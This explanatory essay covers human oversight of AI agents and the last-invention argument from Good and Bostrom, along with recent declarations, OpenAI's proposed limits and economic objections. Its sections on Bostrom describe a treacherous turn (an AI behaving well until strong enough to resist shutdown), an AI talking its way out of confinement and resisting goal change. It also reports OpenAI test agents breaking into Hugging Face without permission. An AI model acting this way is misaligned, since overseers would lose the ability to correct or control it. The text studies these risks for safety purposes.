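# Human oversight of increasingly powerful AI and the last-invention argument

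## What is human oversight of AI, and what kind of system is overseen?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of arrangements that let people understand what an AI system does, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. Researchers have studied the supervision of automatic machinery in cockpits, nuclear power stations and factories for decades. Overseeing AI agents is a newer problem. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. Part of the case for overseeing agents is practical, and part concerns the longer term. According to the last-invention argument, a machine that is better than people at inventing could end their chance to correct a mistake in building it.

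Suppose a retailer asks an AI agent to tidy its customer database and gives it a login that can read, change and delete data. In twenty minutes the agent merges duplicate customer records and renames some columns. It then lists tables that no program has read for six months, planning to delete them. One of them holds old sales records that a tax program reads every January, but the agent's instructions don't mention that program.

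To oversee this job, a person has to know that a deletion is coming, which table it will remove, and that someone reads that table once a year. The last fact isn't in the agent's log, and perhaps only someone in the accounts department knows it. The person also has to decide what the agent should do. Keeping the tax table is an easy decision, since deleting it would save almost nothing in storage. It is harder to decide whether to merge the records of two customers called J. Smith at one address, because either choice could be wrong. Finally, the person has to be able to suspend the agent's login before the deletion runs, and have the authority to do so without first finding a manager. Once the table has been deleted, a stop button is useless, and the table can be recovered only if someone kept a backup.

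### The definition and its three conditions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework paper that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, gives the fullest recent definition of human oversight. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe.

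Oversight must be deliberate, so an organisation has to assign someone the job, train them and give them time to do it. A colleague who happens to notice something odd does not count. Oversight must also be effective. A supervisor who signs off four hundred requests a day but prevents no harm has not provided effective oversight, even if the paperwork is complete.

Gaube and colleagues say that when oversight aims to catch errors, its success depends on whether the errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available intervention works.

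Detectability depends on what information reaches the overseer and when. It is lower when the relevant signs are hidden, arrive late or are spread across several systems, as at the retailer, where the agent's log and the tax program's schedule are kept in different places. Identifying an error depends on the overseer, who has to notice the sign and read it correctly. Poor screens and inadequate training make this harder, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. To intervene successfully, the overseer needs authority, skill and the willingness to use them, and there has to be some action that can still help.

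All three conditions have to hold for the same error, so their probabilities multiply:

P(harm averted) = P(detectable) × P(identified, if detectable) × P(intervention works, if identified)

Suppose 90 per cent of an agent's errors leave a visible sign, the supervisor recognises 80 per cent of those, and she intervenes in time in 70 per cent of the cases she recognises. She prevents about half of the harm (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504), although none of the three rates looks alarming by itself. If any of them falls to zero, she prevents none of the harm, so a better dashboard doesn't help a supervisor who has no power to stop the system.

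Oversight can have aims besides catching errors. Gaube and colleagues also describe handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and synergy, in which the person and the system together can do better than either would alone. Synergy is the most demanding aim because the person must also accept correct outputs. For example, a supervisor who blocks every deletion saves the tax table but also prevents the system from tidying the database.

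According to the same paper, badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. This creates an illusion of control, which can be worse than openly admitting that nobody is in charge, because managers and customers rely on a safeguard that does not exist.

### Supervising a system and supervising its developer

The person at the screen is rarely the only overseer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, people stop or change a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, they review many outputs over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, they enforce legal and contractual duties. At the retailer, a database administrator might halt one deletion, an engineer who reads a month of logs might remove the agent's permission to delete anything,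 and a compliance officer might check that the company still holds the records tax law requires.

All these people supervise a system in use. "Oversight" is also commonly used to mean that the public, a parliament or a regulator supervises the company that built the system. The two meanings are easy to confuse because one law often covers both, as the European Union's AI Act does. According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee how they function. It also requires documentation, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, which help authorities supervise the company.

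Supervision of an AI system and supervision of its developer can each exist without the other. A developer might watch its agents closely but tell outsiders nothing about them. A regulator might have all of a developer's documents even though nobody on the developer's night shift can halt an agent. "Human oversight" fits supervision of the system, and "public oversight" is a better name for supervision of the developer.

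The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, so their staff may struggle to understand and verify the arrangement. An outsider who asks whether people oversee a company's agents therefore needs some way to check the answer.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

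Oversight arrangements also differ in when people exercise control. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts without prior approval while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part in routine operation, although designers set limits and fallbacks in advance.

Sharma and Pursiainen, who write about AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, match the form of oversight to the task. Balancing the load on a grid takes milliseconds, and people are too slow for it, so the machine can do it alone, provided engineers have built in safeguards. Predictive maintenance can run with a human on the loop, who takes over if the system misreads a physical fault. Restoring service after a failure calls for a human in the loop, because a mistake could do major damage before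 anyone had time to reverse it. For crises they add a human-in-command role, in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the points at which the system must escalate a decision.

The practical difference between being "in" and "on" the loop is what happens when the person does nothing. If the retailer's supervisor goes to lunch, the deletion waits for her if she is in the loop but runs without her if she is on it.

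A human on the loop can stop an action only if she reacts before it finishes. An agent can delete a table in a second, so a supervisor who reads the log every ten minutes is in practice out of the loop, at least for deletions, even if her formal role is to be on it. Putting her in the loop by requiring her approval fixes this, but it slows the agent down, and someone who gets many approval requests may stop reading them.

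Most real arrangements are likely to mix modes of oversight. Sharma and Pursiainen expect infrastructure systems to switch between modes, or to run several at once for different functions. The retailer could let the agent rename columns freely but require a person's approval for every deletion. This is checkpoint approval, in which a human must approve the agent's work only at chosen points, usually before risky or irreversible actions.

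### Capability and autonomy

A system's capability is what it can do at full effort, whether or not its operators permit it. Its autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding each step. A person's place in the loop does not indicate how capable the system is.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is among the strongest AI models in existence. The retailer could still give it a read-only login, have it propose changes one at a time, and let a clerk enter those she agrees with. The system would then be very capable but able to do very little on its own. An ordinary spam filter can do only one narrow task, and without much intelligence, yet it removes thousands of messages a day without anyone approving them.

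A system's capability and its permissions affect risk in different ways. A crude clean-up script with permission to delete would destroy the tax table as thoroughly as the best model could, so weak systems with wide permissions also need oversight. Capability matters most when the limits fail. A spam filter that exceeds its limits is a nuisance, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without permission.

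Autonomy has risen along with capability, though a company could in principle raise capability alone. Bengio and colleagues describe a sharp increase in the use of agents during 2025, with levels of autonomy rising in parallel. In their account, agents differ from earlier generative AI because they can act, directly affecting their surroundings and the systems they connect to. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice about a database, but an agent with a login may already have acted on the same advice.

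### How able are today's agents?

The best-known yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Time horizon* is its term for the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, at which an AI model succeeds with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the calculation works. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes an average of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from length. One way to write such a curve is

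p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

According to METR, a two-hour horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete. It does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. How much autonomy to grant an agent is a separate decision.

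In the table that METR (2026) published in January, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, with a margin of error from 32 to 106 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a margin from 170 to 729. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its method in March, so the January values are not final. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The January release helps to explain the warning, since only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

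METR has since extended the set, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its newest evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times behind the one-week figure are mostly estimates, so the figure is probably right that task length is increasing but is not precise to the day.

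The 50 per cent success rate used to define a model's time horizon is the bigger problem for a supervisor. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in May that success half the time is a low bar and does not show whether a system is reliable. METR's own account of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, supports him on this point. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Nobody could have told from a task's length which group it belonged to.

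METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since each is self-contained and most have answers that a computer can check. Results from real workplaces are lower. OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to company figures that the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On METR's tasks, the equivalent length at about the same success rate is a working week. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over and may have changed their choices as the models improved. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office and none met the standard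 it sets for employees.

Agents that are often right but sometimes wrong, with little warning of which, most need a competent overseer, and each overseer now has a lot to watch. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. OpenAI found that the daily amount of agent work per researcher had grown from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays, counting eight hours of continuous operation as one workday. One person is therefore responsible for about 46 hours of machine work each day. If checking that work took only a fifth as long as the agents had spent on it, it would still take more than nine hours.

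## What is the last-invention argument, and how does it lead to human oversight?

The last-invention argument starts from a machine that is better than people at every intellectual task, including designing machines. It would be the last thing people needed to invent, because it could do all further inventing. But if its builders had given it the wrong goals, it could use the same abilities to keep anyone from changing them, and nobody could repair the mistake. By contrast, a supervisor who misses a bad deletion can usually repair the damage if someone kept a backup.

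The argument comes mainly from the statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Good thought that people needed an ultraintelligent machine in order to survive, and when Bostrom first used the phrase "last invention", he was describing a benefit. Both hoped to make the machine safe chiefly by giving it the right aims. The demand that people keep control of it came later, and it follows from their premises less directly than it may seem to.

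### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre, where he helped to build and program one of the first electronic computers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. People would then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer have to work. The outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good wrote that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

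Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good described how this might come about. He reasoned from evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby, though our ancestors were human for only about the last million. He concluded that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers who had managed that could build one with the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would advance much faster than ever before, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

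The same chapter contains Good's one proposal for putting people in charge. He thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could meet at a summit conference and would presumably decide to merge. Good called this a possible route to world government. His example leaves the decision to merge to the machines, and he did not explain how UN officials would control a machine far cleverer than they were.

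Later writers quote a passage from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a paper based on talks Good gave in 1962 and 1963. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

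Much of this follows from the definition. A machine that beat every human physicist and lawyer but was poor at designing computers would not count as ultraintelligent, so Good did not have to show separately that his machine could improve on itself. He still had to show that people could build it, and for this he offered an estimate. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had objected that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless because having children was an easier way to produce a human brain. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, it was fairly probable that they could make an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

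People who quote the passage often drop the proviso about docility, which turns a conditional claim into a prediction that people will be able to stop inventing. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends the sentence at "ever make". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a discussion of Bostrom's ideas, includes the full proviso.

Good's proviso required only that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, not that they already know how. This is strange for a single machine, because people have little need of such advice if the machine is already docile, and no reason to trust it if the machine is not, which is when they badly need it. The idea makes more sense for a series of machines, in which a docile one, only somewhat cleverer than its builders, explains how to control the next. Researchers who work on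 scalable oversight now hope for something similar.

Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He wanted the machine soon, and he thought people would benefit from it only if they controlled it.

### Bostrom in 2003: the right goals, as soon as possible

Bostrom's early version has the same mixture of hope and worry. His 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. It then lists ways a superintelligence would differ from other technologies, starting with the claim that it "may be the last invention humans ever need to make". Bostrom meant this as good news, because a superintelligence would be so much better at research that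 it would speed up progress in every other field, and it could help end disease and poverty. The wording is close to Good's, although the paper's references do not include him.

The danger in Bostrom's account comes from the machine's goals. A superintelligence might have any top goal, even making as many paperclips as possible. It would plan better than people and could develop technologies they lack, so it might be able to defeat every attempt to interfere with that goal. Confining it to an isolated computer with only a text connection might not help, since it might persuade its handlers to let it out.

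His remedy was to give the machine a friendly top goal from the start. He argued that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, because an agent judges each option by the goals it has at the time. If it wants X and can see that changing itself to want Y would make X less likely, it has a reason not to change. The same reasoning applies to bad goals. A machine that wants paperclips has a reason to stop its makers from changing that goal, so its stability would be a disaster if they had chosen badly.

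Bostrom said the reasoning holds for a machine with a "definite, declarative goal-structure" and a clearly identified top goal, and he recommended building superintelligence that way. This condition has become more important because today's leading AI models are built differently. Developers train large neural networks on examples and feedback, which is closer to Good's forecast that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. No line of code in these networks specifies a top goal, so developers cannot simply read a system's aims and have less assurance that those aims will stay the same.

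On timing, Bostrom concluded that people would minimise the overall risk by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He compared it with advanced nanotechnology, which he thought people might use in war or terrorism with catastrophic results. A safe superintelligence could protect people from that danger, but nanotechnology could not protect them from superintelligence. Let s be the chance that superintelligence leads to catastrophe and n the chance that nanotechnology does, and suppose that a safe superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology entirely. Then the total risk is:

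Superintelligence first: s

Nanotechnology first: n + (1 − n) × s

The total is higher when nanotechnology comes first, as long as n is above zero and s is below 100 per cent. For example, if s is 20 per cent and n is 10 per cent, the total is 28 per cent when nanotechnology comes first and 20 per cent when it doesn't.

But the comparison assumes s stays the same. If people used the extra years to learn how to build superintelligence more safely and cut s to 10 per cent, the total with nanotechnology first would be 19 per cent, slightly lower than with rushing. "Great care" and "as soon as possible" can therefore conflict, and how much delay is worthwhile depends on what people would do with the time. Bostrom returned to the question of timing in a 2026 paper.

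Human oversight plays almost no part in the 2003 paper. In its account, people choose the machine's goals once, at the start, and can then leave many decisions to it, including some moral ones, because it would reason about them better than people could.

### From a benefit to a warning

The documentary filmmaker James Barrat gave the phrase a darker meaning in his book *Our Final Invention* (2013). An excerpt was published under the headline *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good had written about the last invention that people *need* to make, after which they would no longer have to invent, whereas in the headline people may stop inventing because they have lost the chance.

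Barrat restored both sentences that other writers tended to omit, the opening about survival and the proviso about docility. He also reported that Good had changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. Good wrote it in the third person, quoting his old sentence about the survival of man and adding that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

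The evidence for this account is thin, although nothing in it looks wrong. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Barrat got his copy from Good's long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton, and believed that she was probably the only person who knew it existed, so his readers depend on his transcription. The quoted passage does match Good's 1965 paper. It gives the paper's opening correctly and repeats its line that man will probably "construct the deus ex machina in his own image".

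Good named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) emphasised the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine as well as its promise, and suggested that someone start an association to deal with those dangers. By 1998 Good seems to have changed his view of which outcome was more likely, citing rivalry between countries, which even a well-designed machine would not remove. Barrat calls this change a U-turn, which is too strong given Good's earlier warnings.

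Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the warning most fully. According to Brundage's (2015) review, the book has roughly three parts, which cover how superintelligence might arise, why it would be dangerous and what people could do about it. Bostrom quotes Good's passage, including the proviso. He uses the term "control problem" for the difficulty of controlling what a superintelligence would do. He thinks people will probably get only one chance to solve it, because an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent them from replacing it or changing its preferences.

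The book also explains why watching the machine's behaviour might not reveal the mistake in time. An unfriendly AI would have a reason to behave well while it was still weak, because its makers would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. It could cooperate until it was strong enough to resist them, and then stop. Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn. A long record of good behaviour would then be poor evidence of what the machine would do later, since friendly and unfriendly machines would produce the same record.

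Bostrom divides the remedies into two groups. Capability control limits what the machine can do, for instance by cutting it off from the outside world or installing tripwires, which are tests that shut it down at signs of dangerous activity. Motivation selection shapes the machine's goals. Most of what people now call human oversight is capability control, which Bostrom considers a temporary help at best. He thinks the builders of superintelligence will eventually have to get its goals right.

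### The argument in numbered premises

Neither Good nor Bostrom set out the argument for oversight as a list. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument for an intelligence explosion and puts it into premises, but the conclusion of that argument is only that machines far more intelligent than people will exist. An argument that goes on to human oversight needs more steps:

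1. People can build a machine that surpasses them at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design better ones and soon leave human intelligence far behind.
3. From then on, people could not correct or stop the machine if its goals gave it a reason to resist.
4. Nobody can verify with confidence, before that point, that its goals are good ones.
5. Therefore people must keep the power to inspect such machines, to refuse to build or release them, and to stop them.

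Sceptics doubt that machines will take over invention, for reasons unrelated to control. This section assumes for now that machines could do so.

The claim that people could not correct the finished machine rests on its superior planning, the technologies it might invent and its ability to persuade. Bostrom hedged in 2003, writing that the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" be unrivalled and "might" talk its way out of confinement. As evidence for its persuasive ability, he cited an informal experiment in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played the confined machine in a text conversation with a volunteer. The experiment showed that one person could sometimes talk another into opening an imaginary box, which is weak evidence about real machines and trained guards.

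The claim also depends on how quickly the machine improves and whether it has rivals. Bostrom thought the step from roughly human ability to superintelligence might take days rather than years. If it took years, and several developers had machines of similar ability, people would have longer to notice a fault and might be able to use one machine against another. A machine that still relied on people to run its power stations and make its chips would also be easier to stop. These possibilities weaken the claim but don't refute it, because each of these conditions might be temporary.

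The claim that nobody can verify the machine's goals has become stronger as AI has developed. Good saw part of the difficulty in a 1959 article, where he suggested that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. By that definition, machines that learn from reinforcement routinely make judgements. Inspectors can test how such a machine behaves, but they also need to know how it will behave in situations they have not tried, and the treacherous turn would make the tests misleading. The claim is about present methods, however, and better ways of examining the inside of a neural network could make it false.

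Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on a judgement about what is worth risking. Bostrom accepted most of this picture in 2003 but still wanted superintelligence soon, because he thought waiting had dangers too. Anyone who uses the premises to argue for restraint also has to claim that the possible harm is very large and permanent, and that people can accept the sacrifices needed to avoid it.

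### The gap in the last step

A more serious problem is that the conclusion may contradict the third premise, according to which people could not stop the finished machine. If the conclusion that people must keep the power to stop the machine also refers to the finished machine, it requires them to keep a power they would not have.

One repair is to apply the conclusion to the period before the machine is beyond correction. During those years people can still inspect the systems that lead up to it, refuse to train the next one, or stop a project that has gone wrong. The premises do support oversight of this kind, because if nobody can correct a mistake later, all the correcting has to happen earlier. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that the builders give a system bad goals, d the chance that overseers discover this and refuse to go on, and c the chance that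 people could still correct the system afterwards. Then:

P(lasting harm) = q × (1 − d) × (1 − c)

Suppose q is 10 per cent and overseers find half of the faults. For ordinary software, where later correction works 90 per cent of the time, the chance of lasting harm is 0.5 per cent (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1). If later correction never works, that chance rises to 5 per cent. To bring it back to 0.5 per cent, the overseers would have to find 95 per cent of the faults beforehand.

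The fourth premise makes that hard to do. If nobody can verify a machine's goals, inspectors may find that a machine is dangerous but can never establish that it is safe. Followed strictly, the argument then supports refusing to build the machine until verification methods improve, and inspection is useful mainly for improving them. The argument also leaves overseers uncertain about when to refuse. They need to stop while stopping still works, but if progress is sudden they may not recognise their last chance when it comes. They would have to leave a wide margin and accept what they lose by stopping too early.

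Another repair is to make the third premise false by building a machine that accepts correction, a property researchers call corrigibility. If a superintelligence were corrigible, people could keep a working off-switch. But they would first have to verify that the machine was corrigible and not just behaving that way while it was weak. This is a narrower version of the problem of verifying goals, and it might be easier, since the developers would need to establish one property rather than everything the machine values. Nobody has yet shown how to verify corrigibility in a machine much cleverer than its examiners.

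The argument therefore strongly supports overseeing the people and projects that might produce a superintelligence, but it does very little to show whether anyone could oversee the superintelligence itself. It also has little bearing on the retailer's database agent, which needs supervision because it can delete a tax table and would need it even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible.

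The argument also leaves open who "people" are. Good chose the United Nations. Bostrom warned in 2003 that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. A company that kept perfect control of its machine would technically satisfy the conclusion, even though most of humanity would have no say in what the machine did.

### Who draws the conclusion now

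The broadest current statement is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which has 33 principles. Its signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, along with about 900 other people and 313 organisations. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, a coalition wrote the declaration at a series of workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it.

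The first group of principles concerns control. The signatories want people to have the authority and capacity to understand, guide and override AI systems, and a way to shut down powerful ones quickly. They also want independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that people might not be able to control. They call for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

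Several of the declaration's principles fit the last-invention argument closely, although it doesn't use the phrase "last invention" or cite Good or Bostrom. The ban and the early review apply before a system is beyond correction, where the argument is strongest. The off-switch applies afterwards, and would be useless against a machine that could prevent people from using it. The signatories partly deal with this by opposing any design that lets a system resist shutdown, copy itself or improve itself autonomously. In effect, they want developers to keep the third premise false. They also say that AI development must not irreversibly limit people's control over their future, which is Bostrom's worry about having a single chance.

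The sponsors also published a poll of 1,004 likely American voters. Sixty-nine per cent wanted a ban on superintelligence until someone proves it safe, and 80 per cent preferred "humans in charge", with strong oversight and limits, to fast and lightly regulated AI. Respondents had to choose between two packages, so the 80 per cent figure does not show how much progress they would give up for a given amount of oversight.

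Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes a longer case in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, revised March 2025) for closing the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose. If companies keep racing, he expects AI to replace people because it is faster and cheaper, first in the economy, then in making their decisions, and eventually in controlling civilisation. Control could pass to machines without any sudden explosion, as people handed over one task after another because the machine did it better. This is closer to the worry about international rivalry that Good expressed late in life than to Good's 1965 argument.

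Aguirre wants governments to set limits on AI development, as they have for nuclear technology and biological engineering of humans, while leaving room for AI that works as a tool. He does not treat the decision as final. *Keep the Future Human* ends by saying that people could still choose to go further, given strong safety guarantees and after a global discussion. One of the better reasons for refusing first is that people who wait can change their minds later, while people who build the machine may not be able to, if Bostrom is right. In the subtitle of his later *Control Inversion*, Aguirre claims that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". If so, a government or company that won the race to build them would not control them.

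Surprisingly, support also comes from OpenAI, which is trying to build such systems. In early November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this requirement should ultimately constrain progress in AI, as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reported. On 30 November he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

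Altman's post on X that day, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) printed in full, does not contain the phrase "last invention" or mention Good or Bostrom. His reasoning also differs from theirs in an important way, because his case for limits does not depend on the premise that nobody can verify the machine's goals. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI holds that even a perfectly aligned system, meaning one whose goals are exactly what its developers intended, could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

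It depends instead on a belief that human control is valuable for its own sake. Someone who cares only about results has little reason to limit a perfectly aligned machine, but there is good reason to limit it if people should govern themselves even when they do it worse. In 2003 Bostrom was content for people to leave many decisions to a friendly superintelligence that would decide better than they could. Altman seems to value human control for its own sake. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he rejected even a gradual handover of control to AI and said that people should keep the ability to make decisions and to invent things, whereas Good saw freedom from the need to invent as part of the promise.

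OpenAI's proposal is still an outline. The company favours measuring capability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the company has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that did not. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in shared rules, since they would bind its competitors. It says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

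## Will machines take over invention from people?

The last-invention argument depends on a machine that can invent without people. If AI did nearly all the research but still needed people at some point, they would keep a part in it and perhaps a chance to stop it. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, doubts that invention will stop needing people. He gave his reasons in a March 2026 essay that several newspapers carried, including Arab News under the title *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?* Frey grants, for the sake of argument, that future systems could learn, experiment and find new solutions far beyond the reach of today's models, but he objects that invention also requires other things.

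### Frey's objections

Frey compares discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, although nothing was wrong with its engines or software. Similarly, AI might greatly speed up early medical research, but a new drug helps nobody until someone has run clinical trials, satisfied a regulator and manufactured it at scale. As machines take over the early steps, Frey expects people to move to the steps that remain.

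This argument is convincing for drugs but less so for AI itself. A developer can test a new way of training a model without patients or a factory. Good's intelligence explosion needs only machines that design better machines, so a slow drug regulator would delay many of the benefits of AI without delaying the explosion. However, AI research has its own slow steps, such as experiments that need scarce chips.

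Frey also argues that AI would have to outperform people who use AI, which is harder than outperforming people working alone. If people and machines have different blind spots, the two together will do better than either. He uses the board game Go as an example. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, but in 2023 researchers showed that an amateur could reliably beat the best programs by steering them into positions unlike those in their training. A machine can therefore look unbeatable and still have a serious fault, which is a good reason to keep people looking for faults. But the example doesn't show that a person and a Go program play better together than the program alone, because the amateur was playing against the program. A human partner helps only if she can tell which of the machine's suggestions are wrong.

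People also have know-how that they have never written down. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to Henry Ford's factories because no blueprint showed how the workers arranged and ran production. Rivals found Toyota's methods hard to copy for the same reason. Frey considers whether companies could put cameras and microphones everywhere and let AI learn from the recordings, but he answers that workers might not cooperate and that European privacy law would get in the way.

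The delegations did learn something by watching, though, so an observer who can visit and practise can learn some unwritten knowledge. AI research may also be easier to learn from records than car-making was, since researchers leave code, experiment logs and years of messages. Frey's point will probably hold longest for work with physical materials or people.

Frey's objection about responsibility is his least developed. He writes that the last-invention claim needs a world "where responsibility can be automated along with cognition", and that we do not live in one. Someone has to answer for a drug that harms patients, and a court cannot usefully fine a program. But the person who answers for an invention need not be the inventor. A company director could sign for an AI-designed drug that she did not understand. The law would require her involvement, but she would not be inventing anything,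 and her signature would protect patients only if she could check the work.

### Automating most of research, or all of it

Economists have a more exact version of the weakest-link objection. The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* traces it to William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that the slowest-improving part of an economy can hold back the rest. The essay gives the example of an economy that produces only opinion articles and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but does nothing for construction, the economy might only double, because people still want buildings and articles are poor substitutes for them.

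The same reasoning applies inside a single research project. Suppose a project takes 100 working days, and AI makes 90 of them instant but leaves the other 10 unchanged. The project now takes 10 days, so it runs ten times faster. No further improvement in the AI can make it faster still unless it also shortens those last 10 days. Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

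Here a is the share of the original working time that AI affects, and k is how many times faster AI makes that part of the work. If a is 90 per cent, an AI that works ten times faster than people speeds up the whole project 5.3 times, and one that works a thousand times faster speeds it up 9.9 times. The project cannot be sped up more than ten times, however capable the AI is.

An intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating. If one essential step stays at human speed, research speeds up for a while and then stops accelerating. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that such steps can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates much of the production of ideas. Matt Clancy, whom the Gradient essay quotes, compares invention to a class project in which nobody may leave until every student has finished.

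The limit rises, however, if AI takes over more of the work. The maximum speed-up is tenfold when AI does 90 per cent of the work, twentyfold at 95 per cent and a hundredfold at 99 per cent. Small gains in automation near the end therefore raise the limit far more than large ones at the start, and a long period of modest acceleration would not prove that AI can never take over the remaining steps. Researchers can also redesign a project so that it no longer needs the slow step.

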